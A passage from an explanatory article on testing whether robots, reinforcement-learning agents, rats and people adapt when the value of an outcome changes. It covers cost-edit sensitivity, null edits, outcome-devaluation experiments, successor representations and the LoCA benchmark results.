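which is also what one gets by differentiating g/(1 + θ) directly. At g = θ = 1 the best command is 0.5 and the slope is −0.25. Raising θ to 1.1 should therefore lower the command to about 0.475, and the exact minimum is 0.476. For larger edits the straight line is a poor guide. If the engineer removes the effort charge altogether, the formula predicts a command of 0.75, while the true minimum is 1. For an ablation or a swap she should find the new minimum directly.

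The formula fails where a limit holds the action in place. Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give the example of minimizing (x − θ²)² when x must stay between −1 and 1. As θ rises from 0 to 1, the best x equals θ², with a slope of 2θ. Beyond 1, x stays at the limit and the slope is 0. At exactly 1 the slope is undefined because the curve has a corner. Likewise, a robot already at full speed would not speed up if the penalty on effort were lowered, even with a perfect planner.

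*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the two fields, gives three conditions that together guarantee the slope exists if the cost and the limits are smooth. The limits in force must be independent of one another, each must actually constrain the solution, and the cost must curve upward in every direction they leave open. Many solvers soften the limits slightly, which rounds off the corners and gives an approximate slope everywhere. Frey and colleagues also warn that some software calculates the slope from a simplified version of the problem, which can make the slope badly wrong.

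A cost with several minima causes a different error. Gould and colleagues analyze a function with three level points, and the formula gives the right slope for each but doesn't show which is lowest. If a robot steers continuously at the fork, its cost has one minimum for each route. A small change in w hardly moves either minimum, so the formula predicts almost no response, which is correct until w passes 3. The other minimum then becomes the lower one, and a planner that searches widely will jump to it, but a planner that only makes small adjustments to its previous plan may stay where it is.

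The minimum may also be nearly flat. In a wide corridor, the robot's distance from the wall might make almost no difference to the cost. The factor ∂²J/∂u² is then close to 0, and the predicted response is very large or undefined. The robot could drive anywhere in the corridor before and after the edit, so a change in its position would be weak evidence of anything. *Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming* (2025), a tutorial, cautions that practical problems often violate the formula's assumptions, including that the solution still exists and is unique after a slight change.

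### Edits that should change nothing

A robot might change its route after any edit, perhaps because unfamiliar numbers disrupt its search. The engineer therefore also makes null edits, which change the cost but should not change the best action. At the fork, she can raise w from 5 to 8. This changes w by as much as lowering it from 5 to 2, but the long route still has the lower cost. If the robot switches routes after both edits, it is not responding as a planner would.

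Raising w to 8 is a null edit only at some forks. Where the dry route is 6 steps longer, raising w from 5 to 8 switches the planner from the short route to the long one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that multiplying the reward by a positive number preserves the optimal policy in every environment, and so does potential-based shaping. Skalse and colleagues later used shaping to show how much of a reward can't be inferred from behavior. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The engineer knows both routes and their costs, so she can use edits that are null only at a particular fork as well as those that are null everywhere.

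Even multiplying every cost by 10 can change a robot's behavior. The totals become 90 and 70, and an exact planner still takes the long route. But a Boltzmann-rational planner chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−J/λ), where λ is 1/β. At λ = 1, it originally takes the long route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and the short route on about one trip in eight. After the edit, the exponent is −20 instead of −2, so the robot almost never takes the short route. To make the edit null for this planner, the engineer has to multiply λ by 10 too. Whether a cost is large depends on how far apart the plans' total costs are. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of planners with learned world models, therefore suggests considering the spread among candidate plans when carrying a cost weight over to another kind of planner.

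At the fork, adding 1 to the cost of every step raises the long route's total more, because that route has more steps. The totals become 13 and 14, so a planner should switch routes, which means this is not a null edit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out a similar problem with rewards, where a bonus for every step can favor longer trips or a delayed ending. Adding the same fixed amount to every plan's total is a null edit for both the exact planner and the random one.

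Gould and colleagues show that applying an increasing function such as a logarithm to J leaves its minimum in the same place. For this to hold, the engineer has to apply the function to the plan's total cost, not to the cost of each state. The short route's total is 9 and the long route's is 7. Their square roots are 3 and 2.65, so the long route still has the lower cost. If she takes the square root of each state's cost instead, the short route costs 1 + 1 + 2.45 + 1 = 5.45 and the long one still costs 7, so the planner should switch to the short route.

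Potential-based shaping needs the most care. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of each step, as it would to a reward. The course notes *Reward Shaping* give a version in which Φ can vary with time. The added term depends on two successive states, but a cost module like LeCun's scores one state at a time. To make the edit inside the module, the engineer must also give it the previous state. Ignoring discounting, each intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once along the route, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). Both routes start at the fork and end at the same dock, so their totals change by the same amount.

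If the routes led to different docks, the last value of Φ could change which route has the higher total. With Φ = 0 at the fork and at the short route's dock, and Φ = 4 at the long route's dock, the shaped totals would be 9 for the short route and 11 for the long one. To avoid this, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires Φ to be 0 in every state where an episode can end. More generally, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that any shaping term that remains at the end of an episode must not depend on the agent's actions.

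A planner that looks only H steps ahead has this problem at every fork, because its predictions stop before the trip does. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the leftover amount as γᴴΦ(s at step H) − Φ(s at step 0), which depends on where the prediction stops. Suppose the engineer sets Φ = 3 for the second state of the long route and 0 everywhere else. The edit adds 3 to the cost when the robot enters that state and subtracts 3 when it leaves, so the full planner's totals are still 9 for the short route and 7 for the long one. The short-horizon planner predicts the addition but not the subtraction, and its frozen critic still adds 5 for the rest of the trip. The long route now seems to cost 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, compared with 9 for the short one, so the robot switches. For this robot, the edit is null only after the critic is retrained on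 the new cost, when its estimate includes the subtraction and falls from 5 to 2, restoring the original choice.

### Scoring the response

At the fork the engineer can simply count how often the robot takes the predicted route. When there are many possible plans, it helps to measure how much of the possible improvement the robot achieves. The following score is an illustration, not an established measure:

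score = (J′(old) − J′(observed)) / (J′(old) − J′(best))

J′ is the total under the new cost. "Old" is the behavior from before the edit, "observed" is the behavior after it, and "best" is the lowest-cost plan. At w = 0 the old route costs 7 and the best costs 4, so a robot can lower its cost by at most 3. If it takes the short route on half of its trips, its average cost is 5.5 and its score is (7 − 5.5)/3 = 0.5. A robot that never switches scores 0, and one that always switches scores 1. The score can also be negative. A robot that took ten dry steps to reach the dock would score (7 − 10)/3 = −1.

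Multiplying J′ by a positive number or adding a fixed amount to every plan's cost doesn't change the score. But when the old plan is still the best one, as at w = 4, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. The score is also unstable just below the threshold. At w = 2 the possible saving is only 1, so a robot that takes the short route but wastes one step scores 0, the same as a robot that ignores the edit. An average score of 0.5 could come from a robot that switches routes on half its trips or from one that always takes a third route with a cost of 5.5, so the engineer should report the individual trips too.

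A planner that chooses at random should score below 1. With λ = 1 and w = 5, it already takes the short route on 12% of trips, so its old behavior averages 6.64 under the new cost. With w = 0, it takes the short route on 95% of trips, for an average of 4.14. Its expected score is therefore (6.64 − 4.14)/(6.64 − 4) ≈ 0.95, and the engineer should compare the robot's score with 0.95.

### How many trips?

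If the planner is exact and its surroundings never vary, repeating a trip at the same fork gives the same result, so testing different forks is more informative. Suppose the engineer builds five forks where the dry route is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 steps longer than the wet one. With w = 5, a planner takes the dry route at the first four. With w = 2.5, it should take the dry route only at the first two. The edit should therefore change its choice only at the forks with detours of 3 and 4 steps. A robot that changed its route at random would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

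Randomness in the planner makes repeated trips necessary, but it also makes small edits useful. Lowering w from 5 to 4 has no effect on an exact planner, but with λ = 1 it raises the share of trips on the short route from 12% to 27%. The engineer needs about 105 trips with each cost to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If she lowers w to 2, the expected share rises to 73%, and about ten trips with each cost are enough. If the robot takes the long route on 20 trips in a row, its true rate of taking the short one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

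Using the same random numbers before and after the edit reduces noise. An and colleagues do this for the cross-entropy method, in which a planner scores a batch of random plans, keeps the best group and draws the next batch from near that group. Two runs return the same action if they start alike, use the same random numbers and keep the same group in every round. Once the groups differ, later batches also differ, so a slight edit may lead to a very different plan.

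*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* shows how easily noise can be mistaken for an effect. The experiment varied the size and sign of the weight on a term that measures disagreement among the predictions of the agent's world model. On three of the four tasks, some negative weights raised the success rate, but on the fourth every negative weight lowered it. The runs used the same starts and goals, but some randomness inside the world model differed between them. On the Reacher task, the improvement at the stronger negative weights shrank when the evaluation covered more random seeds. Even with the weight held fixed, the first Reacher evaluation gave a higher success rate than every repetition. An engineer who compared an edited agent with that first evaluation alone could have mistaken the difference for an effect of the edit, so she needs to run new trips with the original cost alongside those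 with the edited cost.

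## What did the same kind of test show in animals and people?

Psychologists worked out the logic of this test on rats around 1980. They could not directly edit how a rat computes cost, so they changed how much it valued a food it had learned to work for, and then measured whether it worked less. Researchers have since used this procedure, called outcome devaluation, as the pattern for a reinforcement-learning benchmark and proposed tests of language-model agents.

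The psychologists wanted to settle an old dispute. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) traces it to Edward Thorndike's law of effect of 1911. Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. On this view, the sight of a lever triggers pressing, and the rat doesn't need to know what pressing leads to. Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that a rat presses because it expects food. Both accounts predict that a hungry rat will press a lever that delivers food, so observing this behavior could not show which was right.

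### Spoiling the food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported experiments that tested whether rats' lever pressing depends on the current value of the food it earns. The rats earned 50 food rewards at one press each, then 50 more at about nine presses each. The researchers then taught some of the rats to dislike the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When returned to the lever with no food available, these rats pressed less than rats that still liked the food. Their pressing depended on the food's current value, so it was what psychologists call a goal-directed action. A habit is a response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

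An earlier experiment by Adams had given the opposite result. Making rats averse to the sucrose pellets did not reduce their pressing in the test without food. These rats had trained for five days, mostly on a schedule that rewarded a press only after a varying wait averaging 60 seconds. Adams suspected that the amount of training mattered, and in 1982 he compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, always at one per press. After 100 pellets, the rats with an aversion pressed significantly less than the controls, but after 500 they pressed about as much.

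The lever delivers no food during these tests because food would let the rat relearn. If a rat pressing purely out of habit got a pellet it now found disgusting, the bad taste would punish pressing. The rat would then press less and soon look like one that had foreseen the outcome. Withholding the food prevents this, much as freezing the robot's trained parts prevents new learning. All rats gradually press less when pressing produces no food, so the experimenter compares the rats that now dislike the food with rats that still like it.

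Testing with food instead of without it can reverse the result. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets during each of two signals, and some then acquired an aversion to the pellets. Without food, rats with and without the aversion pressed the correct lever to a similar extent. Once pressing earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. Someone who ran only the rewarded test might have concluded that these rats had been pressing for the food all along.

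Experimenters still run the rewarded test afterwards to check that the aversion took hold. Adams's rats trained with 500 pellets pressed less than controls as soon as the pellets returned, so they had learned that the food was bad. The engineer does the same kind of check when she feeds a stored wet state to the edited cost module.

Repetition alone did not explain the effect of longer training. Adams gave two groups of rats the same number of presses and rewards over either 2 days or 10, and only the 2-day group remained sensitive to the food's value. In another experiment, rats that received many free pellets over nine sessions, and then made only as many rewarded presses as a lightly trained group, ignored the devaluation too. The reward schedule also matters. As Nelson recounts, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats stayed sensitive if rewards depended on how many times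 they pressed, but not if rewards depended on how much time had passed. This difference remained when the experimenters matched how often a press produced a reward, or how long the rats waited between rewards.

A rat that is insensitive to the food's value may still know what the lever does. In 2003, Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a small region of the frontal cortex, in rats with long training, and the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. Nelson infers that the knowledge had survived and that the brain had been suppressing it. Similarly, a stored policy can control the robot's wheels while an intact planner goes unused, so a failed test would show only which of the two was in control.

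A positive result doesn't show that a rat compares long plans. To press less, the rat needs to recall only that the lever yields a certain food and that this food is now bad, which takes one step of prediction. The experimenters also predicted only that pressing would fall, not by how much, so the result is stronger evidence of necessity than of control.

### Making salt attractive

Devaluation by illness still depends on some learning, since the rat has to eat the food and feel sick before the food's value changes. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed an outcome's value without letting the rats experience the outcome after the change.

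Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow through a tube into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signaled sugar water, and a third lever signaled nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

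After at least 50 pairings of levers and tastes, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made all levers attractive. When the rats later tasted the salt in this state, they liked it, but this did not make the lever any more attractive. The lever lost part of its appeal after the rats had recovered for several days.

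These rats could not have been following a stored value, because every value they had stored for the salt lever was bad. They must have remembered that the lever meant saltiness and worked out a new value for that taste. Robinson and Berridge say that this requires a kind of model, one that includes a memory of the taste but not of its ever having been pleasant.

The experiment does not show that the rats planned. Salt had always arrived whatever they did, so a rat planning to get salt would have had no reason to nibble the lever. Robinson and Berridge also cite earlier studies in which rats with a new salt appetite did not pursue actions that would have obtained salt until they had tasted it in that state. In other studies they cite, salt-deprived rats did press a lever associated with salt, but the lever was both a cue for salt and a means of getting it, so that result could have the same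 explanation as Robinson and Berridge's.

The formula they use to describe the cue's attraction has no search in it either. Slightly simplified, it is

V = r + log κ + γV′

where r is what the animal has learned about the cue, V′ is the value of what follows, and κ stands for the state of the body. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −2 and V′ is 0, raising κ to 20 turns V from −2 to about +1. A formula like this makes a cue attractive or repellent without comparing any actions.

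Evolution may also explain part of the rats' behavior. The rats had never been short of salt, but their ancestors had, as wild animals often are. The species could therefore have inherited a tendency to approach anything that signals salt when the body lacks it. Rats with such a tendency would resemble the weight-reading policy, with the body's need for salt taking the place of w.

### Storing predictions instead of values

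An agent can respond correctly to a new reward without planning if it has stored where its behavior usually leads. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes such a scheme, the successor representation, which it credits to Peter Dayan. The value of a state s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ if the agent starts in s and keeps to its current policy, with a visit t steps ahead counting γᵗ. If T holds the probabilities of each next state under that policy, then, as *Reward Bases* writes it out,

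M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

The agent can learn M from experience and store it. It can then evaluate a state without using T or simulating the future.

An agent can start one of two sequences of three states. A leads to C and then E, where the reward is 10, and B leads to D and then F, where the reward is 1. With γ = 0.9, the stored predictions M(A, E) and M(B, F) are both 0.81, so V(A) = 8.1 and V(B) = 0.81, and the agent prefers to start at A.

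The agent then starts from C and D a few times, without returning to A or B, and finds that the rewards have swapped, so E is now worth 1 and F is worth 10. It enters the new rewards in R. The same M now gives V(A) = 0.81 and V(B) = 8.1, so the agent switches to B at once.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same but the paths cross, so that C now leads to F and D leads to E. Starting at B is again the better choice. The agent corrects its predictions for C and D because it has just been there. It stores its predictions for A and B separately and has had no chance to update them, so M(A, E) is still 0.81. The agent therefore still values A at 8.1 and wrongly chooses it.

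| Agent | Rewards swapped | Paths crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Stores only the values of A and B | stays with A | stays with A |
| Stores predicted visits | switches to B | stays with A |
| Plans from A and B with an updated model | switches to B | switches to B |

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this design with people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants first learned two sequences of pictures that ended in different rewards. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards swapped (reward revaluation) or the final pictures swapped (transition revaluation). Afterward, they said which starting picture they preferred. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of planning. In two studies, people adjusted better to changed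 rewards than to changed sequences. A pure planner with accurate knowledge of both changes should adjust equally well to both, while an agent using only stored values should fail at both. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people rely partly on stored predictions.

People might also plan but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a related task, simulated a planner that updates its beliefs about rewards at a rate of 0.9 and about transitions at a rate of 0.3. In the example above, after seeing the swapped rewards once, such a planner would revise its estimate of the reward at E from 10 to 1.9 and at F from 1 to 9.1, and switch to B. After seeing the crossed paths once, it would give C only a 30% chance of leading to F and would stay with A. Seeing them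 a second time would raise this to 51%, just enough to make it switch. The difference between the two conditions is therefore evidence for stored predictions only if participants have had time to learn the new transitions properly.

### When a new reward calls for a new policy

Momennejad and colleagues also changed the reward in a way that an agent with stored predictions should respond to incorrectly. They call this policy revaluation, because the new reward makes it worth choosing an action that the agent used to reject.

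For example, suppose that C offers a choice between E, worth 4, and G, worth nothing, while B still leads through D to F, now worth 6. The agent has learned to pick E at C. With γ = 0.9, it values A at 3.24 and B at 4.86, so it starts at B. Then it discovers that G is worth 7. The best plan is now to start at A and go to G, which is worth 0.81 × 7 = 5.67. But the agent's predictions are based on its old choice at C, so M(A, G) is 0 and G's new reward adds nothing to the value of A. The agent still starts at B, even though it knows every reward and no transition has changed.

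Whether the test exposes an agent's stored predictions depends on how the agent acquired them. The study of drinkers also simulated a successor representation based on random choices instead of learned ones. In the example, this agent expects to reach E and G equally often from C, so M(A, E) and M(A, G) are both 0.405. With G at 7, it values A at 0.405 × (4 + 7) = 4.46 and still stays with B. With G at 10, it values A at 5.67, more than B's 4.86, and correctly switches to A. An experimenter would therefore need to set G to a value like 7, not 10, to expose both kinds of stored prediction.

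This limits what editing a robot's cost can show. Suppose a robot has stored the number of steps, wet patches and carpeted steps on each of its two routes. It multiplies these counts by the current charges and takes the route with the lower total cost. At w = 2 it switches to the short route, as the full planner does. It also switches if the engineer removes the wet-patch charge or adds a charge of 2 for each carpeted step, although the weight-reading policy fails when the carpet charge is added. Yet this robot predicts nothing during the test and only compares its two stored routes. An edit that only changes which of those routes has the lower cost therefore can't distinguish it from a planner.

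Reversing the sign of the wet-patch cost can distinguish a planner from the robot with stored counts. A planner that is free to stay in the puddle will do so, while the robot with stored counts has no count for staying there and drives through to the dock. The engineer could also leave the cost unchanged and make the world model predict a wet patch on the long route. That raises the long route's cost to 12, so a planner should switch to the short one, which costs 9. The stored counts would still give 7 for the long route.

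### Disputes about what the tests measure

Psychologists disagree about how far insensitivity to devaluation indicates a habit. In experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in the 1980s, rats that had learned several actions for more than one kind of reward remained sensitive to an outcome's value after long training, and in one case became more sensitive. Dickinson and his colleagues replied that this variety keeps the relation between pressing and reward noticeable, so the rat continues to act on it. Nelson's experiments support the reply to some extent. Rats with long training regained their sensitivity when he changed the schedule or size of the reward, and he suggests that habits form once the relation between pressing and reward is fully predictable.

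Even the type of food can affect the result. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* used the same procedure to train rats to press a lever for either sucrose solution or grain pellets. The two groups pressed similarly during training, but only the sucrose group became insensitive to devaluation, which the experimenters tested by letting the rats have their fill of the reward. Each group had only five rats, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that a certain amount of training will produce a habit.

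The robot's fork illustrates another problem. If pressing takes almost no effort and the reward has become worthless but not unpleasant, pressing and not pressing have nearly the same value, so a planner has no strong reason to stop. This objection is stronger for an animal that is merely full than for one that has learned that the food makes it sick, and it is especially strong for people pressing buttons for snacks they don't have to eat.

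Researchers have found it hard to induce habits in people through long training. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts and contrasted them with the many successes in rats. An earlier study by Tricomi and colleagues had found that long training made people insensitive to devaluation, but three groups, including de Wit's, could not replicate it. These failures don't show whether people form habits more slowly than rats or whether a laboratory task keeps them thinking about what they are doing.

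Two later studies claim success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* replaced the laboratory task with a game on participants' phones, and found less sensitivity to devaluation after longer training. The most engaged players trained more and earned more rewards, yet they were more likely to remain goal-directed, which fits poorly with the usual account. In an exploratory analysis, players whose learning looked more "model-free", meaning that it relied on stored values, were also more goal-directed, although most researchers would have expected them to be more habitual.

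*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responding in a single session of about an hour. The first version of the task excluded about half of the participants. A version that slightly penalized wrong responses excluded about 30%, but it made the effect somewhat less reliable. According to the paper, nobody has yet compared its measure with other habit tasks or with habits in daily life.

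Many researchers have tried to avoid long training and devaluation by using the two-step task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the standard form. A participant chooses between two options, each of which leads to one of two second-stage states, its usual one 70% of the time and the other 30%. The chance of winning money in each state drifts slowly between 25% and 75%. Suppose the left option usually leads to state X, but this time it leads to Y, and the participant wins. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose left again. A planner will reason that Y now looks good and that the right option usually leads there, and will choose right.

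But Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that under certain conditions learners without a model can behave like planners in this task. For example, they can learn a rule for each place where rewards have recently appeared, such as "if the last win was in Y, choose right". As long as the right option usually leads to Y, this rule, like the weight-reading policy, leads to the same choice as planning without any looking ahead.

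*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* answered the criticism by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that the right option usually led to X. After a reversal, the rule for Y gives the wrong answer until the subject unlearns it, while a planner only needs to notice the change. No single fixed rule works both before and after a reversal, but a subject that learned to recognize the two arrangements could keep a separate set of rules for each. A stricter test would use an arrangement of transitions the subject has never met, provided the subject can learn how the new transitions work without also practicing the choice.

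## Do trained reinforcement-learning agents adapt when their reward changes?

Reinforcement-learning researchers have adapted the rat experiment to artificial agents. In the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, an agent learns to head for the better of two rewards and later learns that this reward has shrunk. It should then head for the other reward, even from places it has not revisited since the change. Several well-known agents with learned world models failed the test. Later experiments traced some of the failures to errors in what the agents had learned about the new reward, so failing the test doesn't show that an agent's reward has no effect on its choices.

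### How the LoCA test works

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues designed the test in *The LoCA Regret* (2020) to measure how well an agent uses a learned model. Researchers usually compared agents by how quickly each learned a single task, but an agent may learn quickly for other reasons, such as representing its input well.

The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T2 always earns 2. Reaching T1 earns 4 in task A and 1 in task B, and nothing else earns anything. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The experiment has three phases:

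1. The agent trains on task A until it stops improving.
2. The reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1, and nobody tells the agent. It trains on task B, but every episode starts inside the zone around T1, so it sees nothing else.
3. The agent trains on task B from starting points that let it explore the whole environment. At regular intervals the experimenters pause the training, start the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

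Phase 2 serves the same purpose as making the rats ill away from the lever. The agent learns that an outcome has lost value but gets no practice at choosing differently when it is farther from that outcome.

In the simplest version of the test, the discount factor γ is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value about every 23 steps of delay. The agent should therefore prefer T1 in task A and T2 in task B, unless that option is at least 23 steps farther away than the other. Changing the reward in one place thus reverses the best choice almost everywhere.

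The score is

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

where fᵢ is the fraction of episodes that ended at T2 in the i-th evaluation of Phase 3, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose the experimenters evaluate an agent every 1,000 steps and get fractions of 0, 0, 0.4 and then 1 from there on. Its regret is (1 + 1 + 0.6) × 1,000 = 2,600 steps. A regret of zero means that the agent went to T2 every time from the first evaluation on. It must have changed its choices because of what it saw in Phase 2, since it had not yet trained anywhere else on task B.

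### The first results

Van Seijen and colleagues first used a 25-by-4 grid to compare agents that learn a model of the grid against two standard methods, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, which learn only how valuable each action is. They then tested MuZero, a DeepMind agent that searches with a learned model and had set records on Atari games. Its task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. T1 was reaching the top of the hill, and T2 was standing almost still at the bottom.

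| Task | Agent | LoCA regret (training steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Learned model, recalculates the value of every state | 0 |
| Grid | Learned model, recalculates only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Grid | Sarsa(λ), no model | 14,920 |
| Grid | Q-learning, no model | 39,520 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best of six settings | 2,240 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, worst of six settings | 6,120 |
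| Mountain Car | Sarsa(λ), no model | 7,300 |

When the experimenters cut its learning rate to a tenth, the agent that recalculated every value took about ten times as long to learn task B from scratch but still scored 0. The agent that recalculated only the current state's value had the same kind of model, but it never left the zone around T1 in Phase 2, so its values elsewhere still reflected the old reward.

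MuZero did much better than Sarsa(λ) but did not reach zero. Running 100 simulations per step instead of 50 made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried PlaNet, an agent that uses a learned model to search for action sequences and has no value function. It could not solve Mountain Car, so it received no score.

In another experiment in the grid, an agent whose model predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680. An agent whose model predicted the state five steps ahead from the first action alone had a regret of 34,770, even though it learned task B from scratch faster than the first agent. The state five steps ahead also depends on what the agent does in between, and the model's predictions reflected the behavior that suited task A. The stored predictions in the psychologists' policy-revaluation test fail for the same reason. Van Seijen and colleagues suggested that a similar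 dependence on the old policy might explain MuZero's result, but they did not test this.

### A pass-or-fail version

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, working with van Seijen, revised the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They still distinguished zero regret from regret above zero, but no longer claimed that lower regret means an agent is closer to ideal model-based learning. Once Phase 3 lets an agent go everywhere, almost any reinforcement-learning method will eventually learn task B, and many things besides a model affect how soon. In the earlier grid experiments, for example, the regret of the agent that recalculated only the current state's value rose from 1,720 to 15,670 when irrelevant details multiplied the number of states by ten. That was slightly worse than Sarsa(λ) without the extra details.

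The regret also depended on the time limit and on where the evaluations started. If the environment involved chance, even a perfect agent would sometimes end up at T1, so its regret would not be zero.

In the revised test, the experimenters measure the agent's average return from starting points throughout the environment and compare it with the best possible return. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best return in Phase 1 and also, given enough training, in Phase 2. If it does so only in Phase 1, it is non-adaptive. If it never masters task A, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 becomes an optional control, which can show that an agent cannot learn task B under any conditions or that its learning has slowed too much to follow any change.

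Wan and colleagues first compared three simple agents in a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. All three used learned models and mastered task A about equally fast. The only one that adapted in Phase 2 predicted one step ahead and kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen states, including states it had not visited recently. One of the agents that failed recalculated only the current state's value, and the other predicted two steps ahead.

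In Phase 2, both of these agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, earned more than either by continuing to go to T1 for a reward of 1. An experimenter who recorded only whether the new reward changed their behavior would have counted the two agents as more responsive than Sarsa(λ), but neither had switched to the behavior that was best under the new reward.

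Wan and colleagues then tested two agents that learn from camera images, PlaNet and DreamerV2. DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience generated by its world model, and that policy chooses the actions. The task was Reacher, in which an agent moves a two-part arm to a target and holds it there. The researchers added a second target and surrounded one of the two with a zone that the arm could not leave.

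PlaNet and DreamerV2 both store past experience in a replay buffer and train their world models on samples from it. The experimenters ran one version of the experiment in which the buffer kept everything, and another in which they emptied it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behavior. In both versions, the agents mastered task A but failed to adapt in Phase 2. DreamerV2 failed because its reward predictions were wrong. With the full buffer, it still predicted too high a reward at T1. When the buffer had been emptied, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but had forgotten the rewards everywhere else.

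From these experiments Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure:

- The agent updates the value of only the state it is in, so news from one place doesn't reach the others.
- The model's predictions assume that the agent will go on following its old policy.
- Old samples in a large buffer contradict the new ones.
- A small buffer loses samples from places the agent no longer visits, and a neural network then forgets what it had learned there.

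They believe that updating too few values partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero computes new value targets only for states it has visited, but this too remains a hypothesis. The experiments that remove MuZero's search altogether instead test how much its stored policy can do alone.

Wan and colleagues fixed one agent, linear Dyna, an older method that learns a linear model and uses it to update values. The original version failed in Phase 2, but it passed once they made it update values at states drawn from a memory of recent visits. When they replaced the linear model with neural networks, the agent failed again, even with the best settings they could find, because of the conflict between stale samples and forgetting.

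### Repairing the memory

An agent in the LoCA test should discard what it learned about the old reward at T1 and keep everything else. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest samples first, wherever they come from. In Phase 2 all the new samples come from the zone around T1, so they gradually replace the samples from T2, which are old but still correct.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed which samples the replay buffer deletes. When a new sample arrives and the buffer already holds enough samples from nearby states, the buffer deletes the oldest of them. To learn which states are nearby, the agent first explores at random and trains a network that places two states close together if one action leads from one to the other.

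With this buffer, versions of Dyna, PlaNet and DreamerV2 with neural networks all adapted in Phase 2. At the end of the phase, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one it predicted the T1 reward correctly but forgot T2.

The estimate of 2.5 is what a model would predict if it averaged equal numbers of old and new samples. If a share p of the samples from T1 are old, the average is

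4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

This falls below T2's reward of 2 only if p is less than 1/3. Until p drops that low, an agent that still remembers T2's reward should go to T1 from most places, given what it has learned. It would fail the LoCA test even with a perfect planner.

The conclusion can also depend on when the experimenters measure performance. In a small grid task, agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in Phase 2 and then got worse. At first, the buffer held more new samples from T1 than old ones, and it still held samples from elsewhere. Later the samples from elsewhere disappeared too. Experimenters who stopped the test near the early peak would have concluded that these agents had adapted.

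Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only reward changes, in environments that are easy to explore. On Reacher, the agent needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. They warn that tasks requiring longer plans might also expose weaknesses in DreamerV2's planning.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the reward model instead. Their agent sorts states into groups with similar rewards and gives each group its own network output, called a reward head. In their experiments it consistently formed three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When the agent receives a reward that doesn't fit, it deletes the affected group's old samples and retrains that group's head while keeping the rest of the world model frozen. It then updates its values using the predictions of all three heads.

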